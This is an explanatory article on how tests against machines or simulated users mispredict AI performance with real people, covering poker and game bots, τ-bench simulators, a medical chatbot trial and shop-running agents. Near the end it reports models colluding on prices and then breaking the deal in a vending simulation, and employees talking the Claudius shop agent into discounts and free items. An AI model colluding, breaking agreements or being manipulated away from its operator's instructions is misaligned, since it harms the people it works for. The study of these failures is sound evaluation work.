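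Some of Libratus's design choices went against the results of matches between bots. Removing unlikely actions seemed to help against Baby Tartanian8, but it carries the same risk as Tartanian7's rounding. The finished Libratus did not do it in the last two betting rounds.

Researchers had also known safer ways of re-solving for three years but hadn't used them, because bots that did so performed substantially worse in head-to-head play. The usual method assumed that the opponent was following the precomputed strategy, so an opponent could exploit it by switching to another. In one small poker game, the usual method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while the safe method lowered it to 10. The usual method did better in another small game, but nobody could rely on it to do so. Libratus used an improved safe method for nearly all its re-solving.

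The machine results predicted the right winner but were a poor guide to the margin. Before the match, Libratus was beating Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb/hand, Brown told Pempus in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. People had beaten Claudico by about 92 mbb/hand. The difference suggests that Libratus would beat people by roughly 10 to 30 mbb/hand, and the team did expect a small edge.

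Subtracting margins works only if they lie on a single scale. Brown thought that the professionals had beaten Claudico largely by exploiting its habits, for example by raising whenever it just called the big blind. Libratus beat Claudico without searching for such habits, and had fewer of its own for people to exploit. The test against Claudico therefore made Libratus look weaker against people than it was.

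### What the nightly patches added

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus mostly followed its precomputed strategy and, like Claudico, treated unfamiliar bet sizes as nearby familiar ones. In Brown's example, it answered an opening raise to 2.75 big blinds as if it were 3. The professionals noticed that it responded badly to certain bet sizes and began using them.

A part of the program called the self-improver dealt with this each night:

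1. It collected the bet sizes that the four players had used in the first betting round that day.
2. It ranked them by how often the players had used them and how far each was from the nearest size in the strategy.
3. It chose the top three, about as many as the computers could handle in a day, and calculated responses to them.
4. By morning, it added the responses whose calculations had settled down well enough.

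Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* contrasts Libratus's self-improver with programs that learn one opponent's mistakes and exploit them. Such a program has to leave its balanced strategy, which lets the opponent set a trap for it. The self-improver used the players' bets only to decide where to calculate further, and the new responses were meant to work against anyone. Libratus also randomly varied its bet sizes in the later rounds by up to 8% from hand to hand, which made it harder for people to memorise good replies.

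*Libratus*, a shorter paper by Brown and Sandholm, reports that the patching took about 3 million processor-core hours, half as much as the original strategy took.

Chou, one of the professionals, told Spice and Allen that whenever they found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day." Brown called the problem with opening sizes "a fairly substantial hole" and credited the overnight work with the turnaround after the first week. By then the players had cut an early deficit of $193,000 to $51,000, according to the South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again*.

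Libratus's lead also grew faster later on. It was $459,154 after 49,240 hands, at the end of the ninth day. We can work out the win rate before and after that point:

| Part of the match | Hands | Libratus's gain | Win rate (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–9 | 49,240 | $459,154 | 93 |
| Days 10–20 | 70,760 | $1,307,096 | 185 |

The rate roughly doubled, but luck could produce a change of this size in poker. The p-value for the whole match implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands. The standard error of the difference between the two parts is about 80 mbb/hand, so a gap of 92 or more in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed.

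Other things changed during the match. The supercomputing centre assigned more machines to Libratus, and the professionals became more aggressive early in each hand, probably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. Brown also describes a day when they re-raised with 80% of their hands because their records seemed to show that Libratus was weak against one size of re-raise. He thought this pattern was noise. If so, some of Libratus's later winnings came from the players' mistaken adjustments.

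The patches probably helped, since they fixed errors that the players were exploiting, but it is hard to say by how much because all four players faced the same updated program, with no unpatched copy for comparison. Even Libratus's win rate over the first nine days, 93 mbb/hand, was well above what professionals consider sizable, though those days already included several nights of patching. The players never retook the lead after their early losses. The match is strong evidence that Libratus with nightly patches was better than these four players, but weaker evidence of how the original version would have done if they had studied it for 20 days.

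### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI ran a far larger public test in 2019 with OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2 with five heroes on each side. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. On April 13 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, although Irpan (2019) notes that OG was only 11th at the time in one ranking based on tournament results.

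Games between machines had correctly indicated which version would do better against humans. According to OpenAI (2019), the winning version took 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost to professionals in 2018, though they played under newer rules that favoured the later version.

Berner and colleagues recognized that one match could not show whether unusual play would beat the program reliably. From April 18 to 21, they opened the program to the public in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 (99.4%). Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

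The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. The humans were probably losing most of these games, but some players may have left for other reasons. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games. Its headline also gives the rate as a share of players, though it is a share of games. About 0.9% of teams won at least once.

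One team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams won three in a row, but that would require more human wins than there were. Those four teams would have at least 19 wins and the other 25 winning teams at least one each, for a total of at least 44. At most two other teams can have won three games.

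Ten wins by one team are very unlikely to be luck when people won only 0.6% of games overall. The team may have found a repeatable trick, or it may have been very good at Dota. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the players who beat the program held the rank of Immortal, the highest in the game, which makes the second explanation a serious possibility.

There is only slight evidence that people improved over the four days. The first human win came in game 459. If people's chances of winning had stayed the same, the first win would have come that late about 7% of the time.

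Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that players had teamed up to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but that nobody found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The number of teams makes this fairly convincing. If each of the 3,193 teams had a 0.001 chance of finding such an exploit, there was a 96% chance that at least one would find it. If each team's chance was 0.0001, that figure falls to 27%. The Arena also lasted only a little over three days and allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so players could easily have missed a rare exploit.

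### AlphaStar and its training league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, repeatedly beat professionals in private matches before losing a live match in early 2019 to one of them, known as MaNa. OpenAI cites that loss, along with its own program's defeats in 2018, in claiming that its program was the first to beat professionals live.

MaNa had experience of AlphaStar before the live match, but that match also used a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as a person does. The result could reflect what MaNa had learned, the new restriction, or both.

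The AlphaStar agents that played MaNa had already trained in a league of different agents, and DeepMind extended the league for a later version. Berner and colleagues describe the league as training agents to beat certain subsets of the others, whereas OpenAI Five played only itself and its past versions. In the later version of AlphaStar, some agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter can use a strategy that would lose to almost any other opponent, as the Go adversary did, and the main agents then learn to defend against it.

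League training includes some of the probing that people do, on a much larger scale, but it finds only the weaknesses that the exploiters can reach. KataGo remained beatable after nine rounds of similar adversarial training, so systems trained in a league still need to be tested against people.

### Telling exploits, skill and updates apart

A system's win rate can fall because its opponents found an exploit, because they got better at the game in general, or because developers changed the system. Updates can also hide a fall by fixing weaknesses as fast as people learn to exploit them.

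OpenAI changed its bot between one-against-one matches during a single week in 2017. On Monday, a professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that choice to the bot's training. On Wednesday, the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of its games, apparently to lure other bots into attacking. The team replaced its opening play with that of Monday's version, finishing twenty minutes before the next opponent, Arteezy, arrived. Arteezy lost 10–0 to the combined bot.

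Arteezy also played OpenAI's semi-professional tester, who surprised him with a strategy learned from the bot. The strategy counts as ordinary skill because it works against people as well as the bot.

On Thursday, Sumail lost 6–0 to OpenAI's latest bot, then beat the previous day's version 2–1. The older bot was probably weaker, but Sumail had also just had six games of practice. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by having half the players face the older version first.

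A match meant to measure human learning should keep one copy of the system unchanged, with the same computing power throughout, and run any updated copy alongside it. Players should face the two in random order without knowing which is which. They should also play a different program of similar strength at the start and end of the match, to show how much they have improved in general. Some newcomers should get the experienced players' notes before facing the unchanged copy, and others should face it without them.

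| Cause | Experienced players against the frozen copy | Experienced players against the other program | Newcomers with notes, compared with newcomers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of this system | Improve | Little change | Do better if the exploit is easy to copy |
| Ordinary skill | Improve | Improve | Little difference, unless the notes teach general skill |
| Update to the system | No change | No change | No difference |

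Suppose the frozen copy's win rate falls from 90% to 70% during the match, while the other program's falls from 90% to 84%. If general skill helps the human equally against both, it accounts for 6 of the 20 points, and the other 14 are specific to this system. If the updated copy wins 80% of its games at the end, the updates have recovered 10 points. If the other program shares the weakness, gains from exploiting it will be mistaken for general skill. Several Go programs misjudged the same loops as KataGo, so any of them would have been a bad choice for this comparison.

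Such a test can take a very long time in poker. If luck affected results as much as it did in the Libratus match, a difference of 90 mbb/hand between a frozen and a patched copy would reach two standard errors only after nearly 400,000 hands, split equally between the two copies. That is more than three times the length of the original match.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, controlled better for luck when they tested Pluribus, a six-player program. In the games with one person and five copies of Pluribus, they replayed each hand with another copy in the person's seat and subtracted that copy's result. They also corrected for lucky cards and for the random choices in Pluribus's own strategy, which reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. If that worked as well in a two-player match, the comparison would need about 42,000 hands, fewer than Libratus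 played in its first nine days.

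## Language-model agents tested on simulated users

Some customers try to manipulate AI customer-service agents, but most want the agent to succeed, unlike an opponent in poker or Go. Tests can still mispredict how an agent performs with people, because developers usually replace the customer with a user simulator. The score then depends on whether the simulator asks, answers and complains the way people do.

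### How τ-bench scores an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and orders. The user simulator plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the only correct final state.

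In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows either the return or the exchange, but not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the bottle's return is the only change it makes to the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

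This check is fast and needs no human judge, but it can miss mistakes. For example, an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

Yao and colleagues also measure consistency, with a score called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

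C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials scores 75% for one attempt, 15/28 (about 54%) for two, and 0% for eight. In the original tests, the best agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its score for eight attempts was below 25%.

The customer's wording varies between attempts, but the same model plays the customer every time. Repeated attempts, like extra hands against a fixed poker bot, make the score more precise without making the test more like real use.

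The simulated customers are also unusually clear about what they want. Yao and colleagues tried each task with an agent and rewrote the customer's instruction until only one outcome was possible. They acknowledge that simulated customers still make mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking its features, and argue that real customers do too. That is fair, but the score predicts performance with real customers only if they and the simulated ones make similar mistakes about equally often.

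A later version, τ²-bench, adds technical-support tasks in which the simulated customer can use tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

### Changing only the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent throughout and changed only the model that played the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
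|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The two Claude models differ by nearly nine points, about three times the standard error over three runs each. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training, and the study could not separate these explanations. Either way, one agent's lead of a few points over another means little if the two faced different simulators.

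The team then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. To choose them, the team ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% of the time with the simulator. Those averages are close only because larger gaps on particular tasks cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

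To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations × |success with people − success with simulator|)

For the American participants, this came to 15.1 points.

Some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks may come from how the team sorted them. If an agent can solve a task 10% of the time with the simulator, it will fail all five runs 59% of the time, which puts the task in the 0% group. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way. The agent averaged 68% over all the retail tasks, so tasks that landed at 60% by chance should tend to move up on a second try. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one or two unusual ones could have changed the results a lot.

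The fit also varied between groups of people. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. But each group had only about 160 conversations, spread over six levels of difficulty, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly five points by chance. The differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria are too small to rank the three countries reliably.

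The American comparison is firmer because it covers three age groups. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American English speakers. The calibration errors were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success was statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from dialect.

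The conversations also failed for different reasons. The team read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with the simulator but only 24% of those with people, where they blamed the customer alone for 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's errors and pay too little attention to misunderstandings. The 62% may be too high, though, because participants were following written instructions that they could misread, while real customers know what they want.

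### How people talk to an agent

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison in March 2026. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The messages differed a lot, as these figures for one simulator show:

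| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at the start. In one retail task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed only a name and postcode, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, simulating the user, replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't have the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

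*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference when 146 people used chatbots to plan trips, meals, gifts and lessons. People mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

People complained more bluntly too. When an agent brought up the wrong flight booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and politely moved on to another request. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured complaints by searching for certain words anywhere in a conversation, so their figures show how often people sounded annoyed but not whether the agent's mistakes caused it.

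These differences mostly made the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the highest figure would expect about 22 failures per 100 conversations with people but see about 36.

Four simulators trained specifically to imitate people or play roles had the opposite effect, with success rates below 63.6%. The researchers think this happened because these models had trouble following the task instructions. The four simulators also behaved less like people overall than most general-purpose models did.

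More capable models don't necessarily simulate users better. The researchers scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, combining behaviour, task results and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability did not reliably predict its score.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't solve the problem either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the team asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

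Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results from changing the simulator's instructions. Asking it to be less polite improved the fit for African American, Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved the fit for India, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city worsened the fit for Kenya.

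### Who judges the conversation

Developers also use language models to rate agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that the human participants had rated. GPT-5.1 scored the agent higher than the participants did, by 55% of the length of the scale for seeming human and by 18% for overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

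Simulated users are sometimes harder to please than real ones. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then had a model play each person from a description. The simulated shoppers reported less satisfaction than the real ones. They usually matched their human counterparts on whether to buy something, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A simulator can therefore get a broad result right while poorly predicting what a particular person will do.

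The automatic database check often disagreed with people too. In the March study, 70.6% of the human customers whose agent failed the check thought the agent had succeeded, and a third of those whose agent passed thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. Customers can't see the database, so some may have been satisfied with an agent that had made the wrong change. The check also passes an agent for correctly refusing a request, which a customer may still count as a failure. A high τ-bench score therefore doesn't show that customers were satisfied.

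### Medical advice from a chatbot

The largest gap between simulated and real users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read up to two descriptions of a medical problem, such as a severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They named conditions that might explain it and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

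The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the three models. In a third test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model in turn:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models.

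Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person added more later in only seven of those. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. Many people then left that condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and people were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

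The simulated patients predicted a little over half of the drop in scores for naming conditions, and none of the drop for choosing the level of care. They were also a poor guide to which cases people would find difficult. If they matched people perfectly, a case with scores ten points higher for simulated patients would also have scores ten points higher for people, giving a slope of 1. The slopes for the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33. Those for naming conditions were all slightly below zero, indicating no useful relationship.

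One likely reason is that the simulated patient was a capable medical model. The researchers told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it could still describe the case fully and recognise a good answer. It was also far more consistent than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, its choice of care was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

The trial tested a single simulator prompt, and its participants were not actually ill. It took place in 2024, with models that are now old. Newer models will probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them.

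### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

A simulator that overestimates every agent by ten points would still rank them correctly. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because each study tested only one agent with people.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, give the best evidence in favour of simulators. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for maths tutoring or document writing and rated the results. They then had a simulator repeat the tasks. With simple instructions, the simulator-based ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings for tutoring and 0.55 for writing, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. With the best descriptions of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

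This is a good result, but the descriptions came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, and a developer testing a new product doesn't have those conversations yet. In the writing task, people also gave seven of the nine models similar ratings, so much of the correlation may come from separating the two weak models from the rest. The correlation doesn't show that a simulator can identify the better of two similar models.

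In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using nine agents and 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games. They based their reference ranking of the agents on separate sessions with real users, whose reactions a language model had labelled. The simulator from SimulatorArena agreed with that ranking best, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The simulator with the highest overall score behaved more like real users but matched the ranking on 26 pairs. The difference is small with so few agents, but it suggests that the most realistic simulator isn't always the best for comparing agents.

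### Planting flaws in a simulator

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also examined whether existing tests of simulators could detect flaws. They replayed real sessions with a normal simulator, then again after giving the simulator one of ten deliberate flaws, such as approving broken work, stopping too early, pursuing a different goal, ignoring the user's requirements or debugging the agent's code. They counted a flaw as detected by a set of tests if at least one of the set's scores reliably fell.

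The tests from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a coding benchmark, each detected six of the ten flaws, and those from VISTA, a simulation toolkit, detected five. The behaviour score from the March study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. Some scores improved when the simulator got worse. When every simulated user approved broken work, VISTA's most successful measure scored the flawed group higher than the normal one about 99% of the time.

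All four sets of tests missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's mistakes, accepted its unfinished work and gave it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. Each conversation can look natural on its own, so the bias shows up only in a comparison between agents. Earlier studies have found that language models sometimes prefer their own output, which makes favouritism a realistic concern. Dou and colleagues checked the models they considered as raters for this preference and found no sign of it.

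Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed new tests that caught all ten flaws. The tests had an advantage because the same team chose the flaws and designed the tests to fill the gaps it had found. When the flaw was favouritism, the new measure of ranking agreement fell by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's fell by 0.03, but only the first drop was statistically reliable.

A second comparison showed a clearer difference between the measures. When all the conversations with the favoured agents were biased, the new measure scored the unbiased set higher 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best older measure. When only a tenth were biased, the new measure did so only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

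This check also requires a reliable ranking of the agents for comparison. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built theirs from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. A developer without results from real users can't use the check to find out whether a simulator is biased toward certain agents.

### What simulators are good for

The main argument for simulators is that they cost less than human testers. In 2024 a τ-bench retail conversation cost about 61 cents for the agent and simulated customer together, so one run of all 115 tasks cost about $70. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 on their human conversations, or $11 each, and estimate that simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. Wang, Geng and colleagues add that simulation reduces the need for private data from real users.

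Simulators also make tests easy to repeat. A developer can change an agent and test it again on the same simulated customers, whereas a new group of people might differ from the last one. Simulators work well for finding mistakes that don't depend much on the customer, such as a wrongly calculated refund. They also work for comparing many versions of an agent and discarding those that do much worse, as long as the simulator stays the same.

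The evidence doesn't support using a simulator to predict the share of real customers an agent will help, or to choose between two agents with similar scores. One simulated customer also can't show whether an agent serves different groups equally well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

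Such a check need not be very expensive. If an agent succeeds with about 60% of people, roughly 370 independent conversations are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At $11 each, they would cost about $4,000 per agent.

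## Language-model agents facing people with opposing interests

The simulated customers in τ-bench mostly cooperate with the agent. A poker opponent, or a customer who wants a discount, gains when the agent does badly and so has a reason to look for its weaknesses. Developers often test how agents handle such opponents by having models compete with one another. These contests measure which model does best against other models under one set of rules and memory limits, but they give no direct evidence about performance against people, who may look for different weaknesses and have much longer to find them.

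### Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large contest of this kind on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Leading models from five companies, as of February 2026, played chess, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Werewolf. Werewolf is a party game for eight in which two players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the survivors argue about who the werewolves are and vote to expel someone.

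Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The models had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, and a model that made four illegal attempts at the same move lost the game. In poker, each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. The organisers used duplicate poker to reduce luck, dealing every series of 100 hands twice and swapping the models' seats and cards the second time.

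The poker rules allowed a model to learn within a series. It could read the history of the current series, including the cards its opponent had folded, which players never see in ordinary poker. It was instructed to play a balanced strategy and depart from it when it noticed a habit it could exploit in its opponent. But each new series started with a blank history, so a model could not build on what it had found or pass it on. The professionals who played Libratus had 20 days and shared notes every evening.

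The models finished in very different orders in the three games. These are the results for six of them, with the lowest-rated chess player set at zero:

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (mbb/hand) | Werewolf (place out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −152 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +55 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 | 8 |
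| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 | 4 |

GPT-5 mini lost more at poker than the 750 mbb/hand it would have lost by folding every time, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places higher. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third because it won so much from the weak ones. It could easily have placed lower in a pool with fewer weak players.

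In Werewolf, the results of about 31,500 games among eight models contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each, so a small contest can produce non-transitive results by chance. The lack of cycles among the models doesn't mean that none would appear if people joined in, since the cycle in Go was complete only when amateurs were included.

No people played any of the three games, but professional poker players advised on the instructions. The researchers related the chess ratings to an outside scale by having the models play Stockfish at several levels, using engine ratings from the CCRL list. They also adjusted the rules of Werewolf based on games in which a single model played all eight parts, and the changes reduced the villagers' share of wins from 73% to 57%. Human players might use other tactics, so the new rules may not be as fair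 for them.

Some of the models' weaknesses would probably matter more against people. The weakest chess models often needed more than five retries a game because they made illegal moves, mostly in the later stages. A person who knew this could keep the position complicated and wait for the model to forfeit.

### PokerSkill and an opponent that doesn't adapt

GTO Wizard AI is a poker program that works out a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays, much as DeepStack did. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) offer it as a standard opponent for other programs. They tested language models that received only a description of the hand, and all of them lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/hand.

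Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave the models much more help in *PokerSkill*. Experienced players wrote a library of advice covering 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting sequences. Before each decision, ordinary software identifies the situation, selects the relevant advice and narrows the options to a few reasonable actions. The language model then chooses among them.

With the library's help, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/hand over at least 5,000 hands. GPT-5.5 alone lost 132 mbb/hand, as did the library alone when it took the first action on its list. Together they therefore did better than either did alone, by more than two standard errors.

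The older bot Slumbot lost 194 ± 41 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard in 2022. Li and colleagues describe their ± figures as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. Even if they are standard errors, the difference between GPT-5.5's loss of 57 and Slumbot's loss of 194 is about three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-5.5 never played Slumbot, and GTO Wizard may have changed in the four years between the two tests.

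The full title of the PokerSkill paper includes the claim "expert-level", but GTO Wizard was the only opponent, and no human expert took part. GTO Wizard doesn't adjust to the player it faces. Provost and colleagues point out that a match against it therefore measures only actions that lose money against perfect play, not losses from taking a sound action too often or too rarely. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock still breaks even against someone who plays at random.

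The language models are probably very exploitable. Before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent would know what a re-raise meant. A match can fail to reveal how exploitable a player is. An earlier version of Slumbot, for example, lost about 4,000 mbb/hand to Local Best Response, an algorithm that tests for exploitable play.

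PokerSkill may have a similar problem, because Li and colleagues have published the library. In pots where both players have raised before the flop, for example, the advice is to fold the lowest pairs to a bet of 70% of the pot or more. An opponent who had read this would know how much to bet to make those hands fold. Whether the bluff would be profitable depends on how often GPT-5.5 holds those hands, and nobody has tested it.

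GPT-5.5 could also do better against people than its score suggests. Human players make mistakes too, and a player who loses 57 mbb/hand to a nearly perfect opponent may beat most people. Results can also depend heavily on the opponent. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the older model o4-mini played limit hold'em against two programs. It won 111 chips from one and lost 117 to the other, which aimed for equilibrium play. Each match lasted only 100 games, so the exact figures mean little.

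The PokerSkill result is good evidence that expert advice reduces a model's most obvious errors. It doesn't show where GPT-5.5 would rank among human players or how long a professional would need to find its habits.

### A simulated shop

People have many more ways to take advantage of an agent that runs a shop than one that plays poker, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. A shop's customers can invent stories, make promises and produce documents.

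Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built Vending-Bench to see whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business without losing track of what it is doing. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

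Models have remained far below the human estimate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a three-way test against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The three models could email each other under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude's balance was about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is loose because the models were competing with one another.

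Other models can provide some opposition, including by breaking promises, but all of it comes from programs acting as rivals and suppliers, roles the designers chose in advance.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put the same kind of agent in front of real customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the company's chat system. The software developer Willison, in a piece also titled *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and never let its balance fall below zero. Willison's first thought was whether the staff would try to trick it.

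Employees started pressing Claudius for concessions at once. Anthropic reports that they talked it into numerous discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

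Claudius refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much easier to manipulate over prices. Anthropic suspects this is a side effect of training the model to be helpful.

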